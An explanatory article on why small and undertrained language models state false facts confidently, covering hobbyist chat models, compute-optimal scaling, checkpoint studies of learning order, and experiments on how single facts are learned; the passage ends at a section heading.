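# Confident factual errors in small and undertrained language models, and how to interpret them

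## What small and undertrained models are, and what their false answers look like

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The largest ones cost many millions of dollars to train, but since late 2025 anyone with about $100 has been able to train a small one from scratch. Such a model can hold a conversation in grammatical, confident English, but much of what it writes is false. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Models of every size hallucinate, but weak models do so even about things any reader can check.

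Several hobbyists have built chat models with nanochat, a set of training programs that Andrej Karpathy published in October 2025. In the blog post *nanochat*, Willison (2025) gave the prompt "Tell me about dogs" to one such model with 561 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The reply was written in the voice of a "veterinary doctor" who had worked with "over 1,000 dogs" and found it rewarding, and it broke off when the program reached its length limit. It contained almost nothing about dogs. Its only checkable claims were about the speaker's career, and they were false because the model has never worked as a vet.

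Maher (2026) published *Chinchilla-1-73M*, a much smaller model of the same design, with 73.5 million parameters. (DeepMind's Chinchilla is a different model, nearly a thousand times larger.) Maher's model placed Paris in the northern United States, described a mountain called "Krasnarol", and listed "Rentalist" and "Operationalist" among the branches of the US government. It also gave 15 × 37 as 375 instead of 555.

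A larger nanochat does better on easy questions. The online book chapter *Hello model!* includes conversations with a version that cost about $800 to train. This model correctly said that Paris is the capital of France and is in the north of the country. But when it added five croissants to two macarons, it got seven and then concluded that there were 3.4 items to eat. It also listed samgyeopsal, which is pork belly, as a barbecue sauce among Korean pizza toppings.

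The documentation for *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) compares using the $100 model to "talking to a kindergartener" and adds that such models "hallucinate a ton, a bit like children". *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Karpathy also called them "very young children" on X. The comparison fits the models' errors better than their writing style. Adults use a child's way of speaking to judge how much to believe, but readers don't have that cue with these models, which can write like a courteous, professional vet in a way that a five-year-old does not.

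### How a model learns and how it writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Dobson's *nanochat*, the model card (a document released with a model to describe it) for the copy that Willison used, gives an average of 4.8 characters per token and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a training program shows the model a passage of ordinary text and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The loss, which measures how bad the predictions were, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability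 of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Dobson's copy went through 11.2 billion tokens of educational web pages in about three hours. During pretraining, a training program also saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but has not learned to reply to anyone. Chat fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations, teaches it to answer. *Mr. Chatterbox (340M)*, the model card for a chatbot trained on nineteenth-century British books as a course project, reports that the base model gave a responsive answer to 3 of 25 test prompts and never ended its turn. After fine-tuning, it answered 19 responsively and ended its turn every time. A language model scored the replies, and with so few prompts a difference of two replies changes a rate by eight percentage points, but the rise from 3 to 19 is much larger than that. The base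 model already wrote in the period style in 84% of its replies. The fine-tuning material for nanochat was mostly a large collection of chat conversations, with school mathematics and exam questions mixed in. A model also picks up an expert's manner from such conversations.

To answer a question, the finished model again computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a model might put 98% on "Paris" and spread the rest over "the", "a" and thousands of others. The surrounding program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a marker that ends the turn or reaches a length limit. Setting a parameter called temperature below 1 makes the likely tokens even more likely, while setting it above 1 makes the unlikely ones more likely. Many programs also restrict the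 draw to the most probable tokens, such as the top 50. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

Sampling can also spoil an answer that the model is able to give. Yates's *WillyGPT*, the model card for a 1.68-billion-parameter nanochat derivative, describes a spelling test on which the score fell from 99.6% to 18.4% after extra training on mathematics problems. The retrained model could still spell, but it put a probability of 0.999 on the end-of-turn marker where the answer belonged. When Yates barred that marker for the first 80 tokens, the score returned to about 95%.

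### Few parameters, few tokens, or both

People call all of these models small, but they suffer from two different shortages, and a formula from 2022 separates them neatly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

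where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, since nobody can foresee every next word. The term with N is the price of having few parameters, and no amount of further text reduces it. The term with D is the price of having seen few tokens, which a bigger model would pay too. A small model has a large N term. An undertrained one has a large D term, so more training would still improve it substantially.

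The same formula gives the well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget C every extra parameter costs some text. Putting D = C/6N into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues found the two exponents to be roughly equal. If they are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is $(B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, whatever the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and shows that, with exponents near 0.35, the ratio is 20 if B is about 2.85 times A. At that ratio, the best amount of training data is about 8 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters and 20 billion for a model with one billion.

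Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule on large models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, just over one per parameter. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models had to answer without consulting any text, Chinchilla scored 73.2% and Gopher 63.6%, each after seeing five worked examples. A large model can therefore be undertrained, and here the same compute produced better factual recall when it was spent on more text rather than more parameters.

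The 561-million-parameter nanochat meets the rule almost exactly, but it is still lightly trained. The rule only settles how to spend a fixed training budget, not when more text stops helping. A company that expects to run a model many millions of times has good reason to train far past the rule, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Open-weight models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI of models that anyone can download, estimates that training tokens per active parameter (one that the model uses for a given token) have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

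The smallest commercial models have gone much further. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*, an announcement from March 2026, describes a model with 350 million parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. *LFM2.5-230M*, announced three months later, describes one with 230 million parameters and 19 trillion tokens. The original Mr. Chatterbox, the Victorian chatbot that the course project set out to replicate, is almost the same size as the 350-million-parameter model, but its maker, Trip Venturella, had only 28,035 digitised books to train it on. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, noted that this was less than half the text needed under the 20-to-1 rule, and guessed that a useful conversational partner would need at least four times as much text.

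| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| WillyGPT | 1.68 billion | 11 billion | 6.5 | Yates |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 2.93 billion | 8.6 | Willison |
| nanochat ($100) | 561 million | 11.2 billion | 20 | Dobson |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
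| Llama 3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | Epoch AI |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 | Liquid AI |

Chinchilla-1 is probably both small and undertrained. Maher gives no token total, but the training text came in 11 files, which by Karpathy's conversion rates hold roughly 570 million tokens, or about eight per parameter. The model may have trained on them more than once. Its total of 73.5 million parameters also makes it seem larger than it effectively is, because over half are in extra lookup tables and only about 10.6 million do the layer-by-layer processing.

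Yates compares WillyGPT with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of similar size that was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, against WillyGPT's 11 billion. The two models score almost the same on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, at 53.1% and 53.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, WillyGPT scores 38.3% against Qwen's 59.8%. The testing methods differed, so the exact gap means little, but the pattern is what one would expect if breadth of knowledge depends heavily on the amount of training text.

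Liquid AI's LFM2.5-350M, by contrast, seems to have reached the limit of its size. For this version, the company increased the training text from 10 to 28 trillion tokens and added a large round of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 18.2 to 40.7, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, rose only from 19.3 to 20.0. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 37.4 on MMLU-Pro in the same comparison. This is not clean evidence of a size limit, because MMLU-Pro tests reasoning as well as knowledge. If LFM2.5-350M has reached such a limit, more training text would correct many of Mr. Chatterbox's false answers but few of LFM2.5-350M's. A finding about one kind of model therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

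### Three meanings of "confident"

Chinchilla-1's statement that Paris is located in the northern United States is confident in tone because it is worded without "perhaps" or "I think". Tone is distinct from stated confidence, which is a figure or phrase in the output that expresses a degree of certainty, such as "I am 90% sure". The Paris statement includes no stated confidence. A third measure is token probability, the probability the model assigned to those words, which readers cannot see in the text.

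A model can state something in a confident tone even when it gave the words a low probability. Suppose that after "Paris is located in the northern" the model had put 60% on "part" and 5% on "United". About one run in twenty would then produce "United", "States" would almost always follow, and the finished sentence would look exactly as it would have with "United" at 95%. Maher writes that the model "fabricates facts with high confidence", but the accompanying examples are plain text without probabilities, so the remark describes the model's tone.

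Asking a model how confident it is may not help. *Hello model!* reports that when the $800 nanochat was asked "Are you sure?" after its answer about Korean pizza toppings, it replied that it was glad to have provided more information about Korean barbecue sauce. A more explicit version of the question got the same reply, word for word. The reply contains no report of certainty, so it is not evidence of stubbornness or confidence. WillyGPT was trained to describe itself as unreliable, but Yates warns that this trained-in honesty does not make its output more reliable. A general disclaimer also applies to true answers as much as to false ones.

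### What the makers report about their models' limits

The reply about dogs, the misplaced Paris and the invented branches of government are each a single sampled output that someone chose to publish. They show that such errors happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen, since another run of Willison's prompt might have produced an accurate answer. *Hello model!* is a partial exception because it prints in full the first five conversations anyone had with its model. These mix right answers (the capital of France, the number of r's in "strawberry", a puzzle about ages) with wrong ones, but five conversations are far too few to estimate an error rate.

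The model cards were written by people who have spent longer with the models, and their judgement is mostly harsh. Dobson calls 11.2 billion tokens "modest by modern standards" and rules out any use that needs specialised knowledge or high accuracy. Yates reports that WillyGPT invents place names and advises readers to treat every specific claim as unverified. A notice on Venturella's demo page, *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)*, describes the chatbot as "prone to confident confabulation".

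Some of its answers have too little content to be false. In Willison's post, the model replied to the question "How should I behave at dinner?" that "one might presume that such trivialities could not engage your attention". The reply sounds assured and suits the period, but it contains no advice. Willison compared talking with the model to talking with a Markov chain, a much older and cruder kind of text generator.

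The course project's version has the more carefully documented failures. According to the card, the model "does not know things." In one answer it described the omnibus as "not yet common", which would place the speaker around 1830, while other answers drew on material from as late as 1911. Three questions about its identity produced three incompatible speakers: one without a body, one who corresponded by post, and a man of business with a wife. Each answer may read well enough alone, and the contradictions show only when someone compares them.

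Maher's card is the most useful of these because it also lists what the model does well. Chinchilla-1 writes fluent, grammatical English and consistently keeps to the conversation format. It can write a correct program for recognising palindromes and use Python to answer a letter-counting question. After about 50 tokens, its replies begin to repeat and contradict themselves. Maher thinks that 73.5 million parameters are too few to store reliable knowledge of the world, but the model was also trained on so little text that the card's evidence can't show which shortage is responsible.

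Maher also compared two fine-tuned checkpoints, from steps 971 and 1,500, on 12 questions checked by hand. The later checkpoint gave the better answer twice, the earlier one three times, and seven questions were ties. Loss on held-out text fell slightly, from 0.4891 to 0.4763 bits per byte. Maher concluded that the 529 additional steps had made the prose modestly more fluent and the facts no more accurate. The evidence for this is thin, because only some of the 12 questions were about facts, and the later checkpoint had also been trained to imitate Liquid AI's 350-million-parameter model, which may have helped or hurt it. A firmer test would follow a single model through pretraining and check its grammar and facts at successive checkpoints.

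## The order in which a model learns grammar, facts and the difference between true and plausible

### One training run in samples

*How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it* (Thomas, 2026) shows what one small model wrote at successive points in its training. The model has 163 million parameters and follows the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It trained for two days on about 3.2 billion tokens of web text, almost exactly 20 per parameter. Thomas saved 57 checkpoints and had each one continue the words "Every effort moves you" for 20 tokens at temperature 1. Each training step, or update to the parameters, used 98,304 tokens, so the step number gives the amount of text the model had trained on.

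Before training, the model produced strings like "esoteric Suns 1896", which contain real words only because many tokens are whole words. At step 617, after 61 million tokens, it produced small words and punctuation, such as "was, in the, a, The". It had learned which tokens are common, but not what order they come in.

At step 1,234 (121 million tokens), the model wrote "take the rest of the mainstay in all of his team". Short phrases such as "the rest of the" are good English, so the model had learned which words tend to follow one another. It could not yet write a coherent sentence, and its continuation did not fit the prompt. Together they began "Every effort moves you'll take".

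By step 2,468 (243 million tokens), the first sentence was complete and had a fitting end, with every effort moving you "to a different country". The next one read "a world map can only see the world map". Its subject, verb and object are in the right places and it stays on the topic of geography, but it shows no grasp of what maps do.

At step 9,255 (910 million tokens), the model generated text in the style of a business website, with advice to "make sure that your clients are satisfied". Thomas found the text pretty coherent by step 10,489, about a third of the way through training, when the model had trained on just over a billion tokens. The samples from the other two thirds are not obviously better, and one at 2.5 billion tokens includes the phrase "a complex issue of complexity and complexity".

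These samples don't test factual knowledge, because the prompt invites motivational prose, which is hard to get factually wrong. The closest to a checkable claim is at step 27,765, where the model ended its text early and began a new one with "Hip Hop: The New York Times, April 23, 2017". By then it could produce the form of a newspaper reference, whether or not the article exists. Thomas illustrates the purpose of further training with the prompt "The capital of France is", which a coherent model might still complete with "Rouen". Each sample is also a single random draw, and Thomas picked the interesting ones, so the step numbers are only a rough guide.

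In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen measured the same progression by training five models with 124 million parameters each and having them complete 100 passages. After 3.3 million tokens, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 33 million, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". After 330 million, the models generally wrote coherent sentences, though about one completion in nine still repeated some three-word phrase at least three times. At 33 billion, one completion described "a beautiful home in the desirable area of North Vancouver", which is fluent and specific but doesn't refer to any actual house.

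Chang and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with how often words and short sequences occur in text. The predictions were closest to single-token frequencies at around 33 million training tokens, then to the frequencies of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences, in that order. Thomas's early samples seem to show the same progression, from common words to common phrases.

### Why grammar comes first

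Every English sentence uses English grammar, but few mention Luxembourg. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often country names appear in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In roughly 4 trillion tokens, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, or about once every 600,000 tokens for Luxembourg.

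If Thomas's web text was similar, Luxembourg had appeared about 100 times in the model's training text by step 617. By then the model had trained on about three million sentences, assuming 20 tokens per sentence. Every sentence showed where English puts articles and verbs, but only a handful of the 100 mentions would have given Luxembourg's size or currency.

The way training measures error also favours grammar. The loss is an average over all tokens, so an improvement counts in proportion to how many tokens it affects. Suppose that 2% of tokens depend on facts, and that learning those facts cuts the loss on them from 6 to 1. The model used to give the right word a probability of about 1 in 400 and now gives it 37%, which is a huge gain in knowledge. The average loss falls by only

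$$0.02 \times (6 - 1) = 0.1$$

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts at a loss of about 10.8. Suppose the loss has fallen to 3.5 by the time the model learns facts, 2% of tokens depend on those facts, and learning them lowers the loss on each of these tokens by an average of 5. The overall loss then falls by 0.1, to 3.4. It would fall by the same amount if the model learned no facts but made each of the other tokens about 11% more probable, for instance by raising a probability of 30% to 33%. You can't tell these two cases apart from a loss curve. The 2% is an assumption, but even at 5%, learning the facts would lower the overall loss by only 0.25.

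### What the checkpoint studies found

*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tracked how a model learned grammar and facts during the same training run. The researchers retrained RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and tested about 62 checkpoints. For grammar, they trained simple classifiers to read properties such as parts of speech from the model's internal activations. The model made 97% of its total improvement on these tests within the first 20% of training. For facts, they had the model fill gaps in sentences, such as one about where Barack Obama was born. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of the training to reach 97% of its best score. Its scores also fluctuated more, and it never did better than guessing on one reasoning test that involved comparing the sizes of objects.

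Those percentages are relative to the model's own best score, so a test on which the model stalled early at a low score would count as quickly learned. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, instead used a fixed threshold, recording when models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed 80% accuracy on each of 91 small tasks. The order was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models learned to copy first. They learned to extract facts from a supplied passage fairly early, and to recall simple world knowledge from memory, such as a country's capital, later.

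Agreement between models dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a threshold relative to each model's best score. Their checkpoints were also roughly 20 billion tokens apart, six times the length of Thomas's whole run, so the study can't show what happens in the first few billion tokens.

Several other studies of OLMo-2 use BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 reached 80% within 25 billion tokens of training. It took at least 300 billion to do reliably better than chance on questions about what a character with a false belief would think, and its scores on those questions stayed erratic.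 *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether models understand what a grammatical construction implies, found that OLMo-2's BLiMP score levelled off at around 50 billion tokens, while its score for meaning kept rising until the end of training.

Knowledge of the world came much more slowly in the smallest OLMo-2 model, which has one billion parameters. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) lists its scores on the science test ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives about 25%. The model scored 30% after about 63 billion tokens and 36% after about 2 trillion. About 30 times as much text raised the score by only six percentage points, although the test measures reasoning as well as knowledge. The score also fell by two points between steps 30,000 and 40,000 and later recovered, but a change of that size is little more than random error on a test of about 1,200 questions.

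One result seems to contradict the usual order. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of 37 early checkpoints of the same model, covering its first 76 billion tokens. The classifiers could detect morally loaded words such as "betrayed" at step 1,000 and positive or negative adjectives at step 2,000. At step 5,000 they could tell when a mild word changed the morality of an action (lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone). They could detect grammatical errors only at step 6,000.

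This would put grammar last, but the order probably comes from the tests. Reblitz-Richardson found that ranking the tests by how well a classifier does from the words alone, ignoring their order, gives the same result. Such a classifier can detect loaded words but not a swap of two words, because the sentence still contains the same words. The study's classifiers also used an average over all positions in the sentence, which obscures word order. By the first trained checkpoint, the model had already processed about 2 billion tokens, nearly two thirds of the total for Thomas's model. The study did not test facts.

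### Tokens and updates

The studies differ on how much training text a model needs before it writes well-formed prose. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, had the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 write short texts at ten checkpoints and used another model to grade the texts' grammar. Well-formed prose appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens, and scores for world knowledge and reasoning rose later. But Thomas's far smaller model was writing well-formed sentences before it had been trained on one billion tokens.

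Much of the difference may come from how often each training run updated the parameters. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists step 928,646 as the last numbered checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model. Over about 4 trillion tokens, that is one update every 4.3 million tokens, compared with one every 98,304 tokens in Thomas's run.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens per update | Tokens read when coherent prose appeared | Updates by then |
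|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 124 million | 33,000 | 33 to 330 million | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Thomas | 163 million | 98,304 | 243 million to 1 billion | 2,468 to 10,489 |
| Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier | 7 billion | 4.3 million | 5 to 13 billion | 1,200 to 3,000 |

The three ranges overlap when measured in updates, but the large model takes far more tokens than the two small ones to become coherent. The comparison is rough because the runs also used different text and settings, and each study judged coherence differently. Still, two models can be at quite different stages of learning after a billion tokens, and the order of learning carries over from one model to another better than the timing does.

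### From plausible to true

After a model learns grammar but before it learns facts, it can get answers right by using shortcuts. Chan and colleagues asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and found what best predicted the model's choice at each checkpoint. At first, the best predictor was how often the training text had mentioned each country. Then it was the name's position in the question, so a model might tend to pick whichever country came first. The countries' actual sizes became the best predictor only later, and only in some models.

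Picking the more famous of two countries often gives the larger one, because large countries get mentioned more. An early checkpoint can therefore correctly answer that Brazil is larger than Luxembourg without having learned the area of either. Asking which country is smaller exposes this. The researchers tested the largest OLMo-2 model, with 32 billion parameters, on nine kinds of comparison, asking each in both directions. At the model's first public checkpoint, fame was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the famous name is usually wrong.

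Whether a model gets past the shortcuts depends on its size and its training text. OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters never did, but the 13-billion-parameter model learned to use the true values after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter one after about 400 billion. Models with 163 million parameters, the size of Thomas's, also failed when Chan and colleagues trained them on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text. When 0.1% of the training text consisted of correct comparisons, these small models began to use the true sizes after about 2,500 steps, and with 1% they did so within 1,000. They had enough parameters for the task, but ordinary text contained too little evidence about it. However, the added sentences used the same wording as the test, so the models may have memorised some comparisons rather than learned to compare.

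A model that has learned a fact may still fail to detect a statement that contradicts it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a tiny model trained on made-up facts. Each training example contained two statements, which were both true in 99% of examples and both random in the rest. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but its internal activations began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500.

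The toy model learned to separate true statements from false ones because false statements come in clusters. After a false first statement, it could predict the second better by relying less on the facts it had memorized. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same clustering in real news articles, where two events from one article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. They also saw the two stages when they trained small models on simple English sentences. In the toy model, though, "true" only means "what the training text usually says", so a popular misconception would count as true.

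### Sudden swings late in training

All this suggests that models learn word counts first, then grammar, then facts, and finally some sense of what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this last stage does not progress steadily. The study tested many checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion).

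One test checks whether a model labels claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The model first sees obvious claims labelled true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). It then has to label a claim that is surprising but true, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", or a common misconception, such as "Frogs are reptiles". The labelled examples fit both rules, so only the model's final answer shows which one it is following.

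Accuracy on this test swung up and down between checkpoints instead of rising. It is unclear how to interpret those swings because, as the test is described, the surprising claims are all true and the misconceptions are all false. A checkpoint biased towards answering "true" would do well on the surprising claims and badly on the misconceptions, so only high scores on both sets at once would show that a model can distinguish true claims from false ones.

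The clearest numbers come from an arithmetic test. The prompt contains solved problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that breaks the pattern, such as 68 − 60 after three examples. A model that calculates the answer gives 8, and one that continues the pattern gives 4. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each later checkpoint had trained on less than 1% more text than the one before.

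Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers, so a model choosing at random would have scored about 50%. The score of zero at 2.19 trillion tokens therefore means that the model was following the wrong rule every time, rather than that it had lost the ability to subtract.

Larger models followed the right rule more often. On a similar test that involved counting letters, OLMo3-7B scored near zero throughout training, and it mostly kept giving the tempting wrong answer to trick questions such as the one about the price of a bat and a ball. OLMo3-32B got these right more often but would suddenly lapse into wrong answers. A small model can therefore look more stable than a large one because it consistently gives wrong answers.

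Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the swings. General noise was not the cause, since scores on ten common tests, including broad knowledge questions, stayed stable across the same checkpoints. The all-or-nothing scoring was not the cause either, because the swings remained when the researchers measured the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. One extra training update barely moved those probabilities, even with a very large step size, so the swings were not simply random variation from one update to the next. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

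The swings are not a sign of undertraining either. Over their full runs, these models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. OLMo3-32B had already been trained on about 68 tokens per parameter when it collapsed.

Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which the model uses. They continued training one checkpoint on text chosen to favour either the sum or the pattern, and the model came to use whichever one the text favoured. This shows that text can affect the outcome, but it is weaker evidence that text caused the original swings, because the original text was in random order and any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should be much alike. Training the same model again with the text in a different order would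 be a better test.

### What one checkpoint says about the next

Grammar scores are the most predictable. Once OLMo-2 had passed 80% on BLiMP, its score did not get worse with more training. Average scores on ordinary knowledge tests are also fairly predictable, since they tend to move by only a point or two between neighbouring checkpoints.

Single answers are much less predictable, even in small models. Chang and colleagues tracked a million individual predictions in their 124-million-parameter models and found that some suddenly got worse while the average loss was falling. They examined 269 predictions that had been highly unstable but ended up very good. In 92% of these, the probability of the right token had at some point dropped to less than a fifth of its earlier value and then recovered. So a model may answer "Paris" at one checkpoint and "Rouen" at the next, and a wrong answer is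 weak evidence that later checkpoints will also get it wrong.

The same prediction followed a very similar path in all five runs, even though each run used a different text order, so these dips were not random. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most recent text alone determines a model's behavior, although Chang and colleagues studied next-word predictions in small models rather than the choice between two rules in large ones.

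An earlier checkpoint can be a better starting point for further training than a later one. Wen and colleagues gave the same extra training in mathematics to OLMo3-32B checkpoints from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. The earlier one then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The researchers picked these two because one had done consistently well and the other consistently badly on their own tests, so the gap is larger than two randomly chosen checkpoints would usually show.

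On the arithmetic test, OLMo3-32B's score collapsed completely between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, then returned to its earlier level by 2.21 trillion. Comparing two checkpoints, as Maher did with Chinchilla-1, therefore can't distinguish a trend from a temporary swing, but testing several neighbouring checkpoints can.

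## How a single fact is learned, forgotten and stored

The checkpoint studies average over many facts, so they don't show what happens to any one of them. Researchers who want to follow a single fact through training usually invent one, so that they know exactly how often the model has seen it.

### Learning about people who do not exist

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. A program drew each attribute at random from a fixed list, such as one of 200 universities or 800 cities, so no attribute gave a clue to another. To write a biography, the program chose a sentence template for each attribute, filled it in and shuffled the six sentences. The main model had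 44 million parameters, not counting its token lookup tables, and trained on biographies of 64,000 people.

Every template put the person's name and the type of attribute before the answer, so a model that had learned the fact could always predict the answer. For each person, the researchers used 20 templates per attribute in training and kept five for testing, so a model that had only memorised whole sentences would fail the test.

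They measured knowledge with the attribute loss, which is the loss summed over only the answer's tokens and averaged over the six attributes.

To interpret that number, one needs to know what a model would score if it knew nothing about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues call this the no-knowledge baseline. It is the best possible loss for a model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about the person, and it equals the entropy of the answers:

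$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of people whose answer is v. With 200 equally common universities, this is ln 200, or 5.3. Averaged over the six attributes, the list sizes give a baseline of about 6.8.

The baseline is lower when some answers are more common than others. If half of the people had attended one university and the rest were spread evenly over the other 199, the baseline would be 3.3 instead of 5.3. A model that always named the most common university would then be right half the time without having learned where any particular person studied.

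### The plateau before the first fact

The attribute loss quickly fell to the no-knowledge baseline as the model learned which answers go with which kind of sentence. It stayed there for a long stretch of training, during which the model could name a plausible university for anyone but did no better than chance at naming the right one. The loss then began to fall again as the model connected names with their attributes.

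The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so this suggests that each person must appear a roughly fixed number of times before the model can start learning about individuals. The same three phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters and in a kind of network that does not use attention.

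Attention layers let a language model draw on earlier tokens at each position, giving some more weight than others. Earlier research found that models recall a fact in several steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then work like a lookup table from names to facts. A late attention layer copies the requested fact to the position where the answer begins.

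Learning is slow until that late layer attends to the name. Before then, when the model gets a person's university wrong, the correction spreads over irrelevant words in the sentence instead of changing what the model has stored under that person's name.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training one model, then training a second from scratch with attention patterns from the first one's saved checkpoints. When the patterns came from after the first model's plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the first model was then attending to the words indicating the type of attribute rather than to the name. This is good evidence that a model builds its mechanism for recalling facts during the plateau, even though its score does not change.

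Mentioning a few people more often can shorten the plateau, because the model can learn from them how to recall facts and then apply this to everyone else. In one run with 128,000 people, a model trained first on a small group and then on everyone answered 94.9% of questions correctly. Training for the whole run on only 83,000 of those people could have given at most about 63% over the full group.

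### Overconfidence arrives with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who did not appear in its training text. During the plateau, its loss on these people matched the no-knowledge baseline, as it should for people absent from the training text. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn about people in the training set, its loss on the absent people rose above the baseline.

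A loss above the baseline means the model predicts worse than if it knew nothing, here because it gives wrong answers a high probability. Suppose the model puts 60% on one university for a stranger and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining 199. The favoured university is almost always wrong, so the model's average loss is about 6.2, compared with 5.3 if it had given all 200 the same probability.

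Confidence here means token probability, so the wording sounds equally assured throughout. During the plateau, another run would probably have named a different university, but afterwards the model tends to repeat the same wrong one.

The model was still less confident about people who were not in its training data than about those who were, so its probabilities contain some information about whether it has learned the answer. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this gap may shrink as a model learns about more people, because a new name would then more closely resemble one it was trained on.

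Fine-tuning the model on biographies of new people also damaged its recall of the original people. Its performance on them collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly.

Further training did not cause this harm when it covered people the model had already seen, but rarely. In a run with 8,000 frequently mentioned people and 120,000 rare ones, each rare person appeared about 11 times, and the model correctly answered about half of the questions about the rare group. Extra training on that group raised the share to nearly 70%.

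### A jump at each exposure, then forgetting

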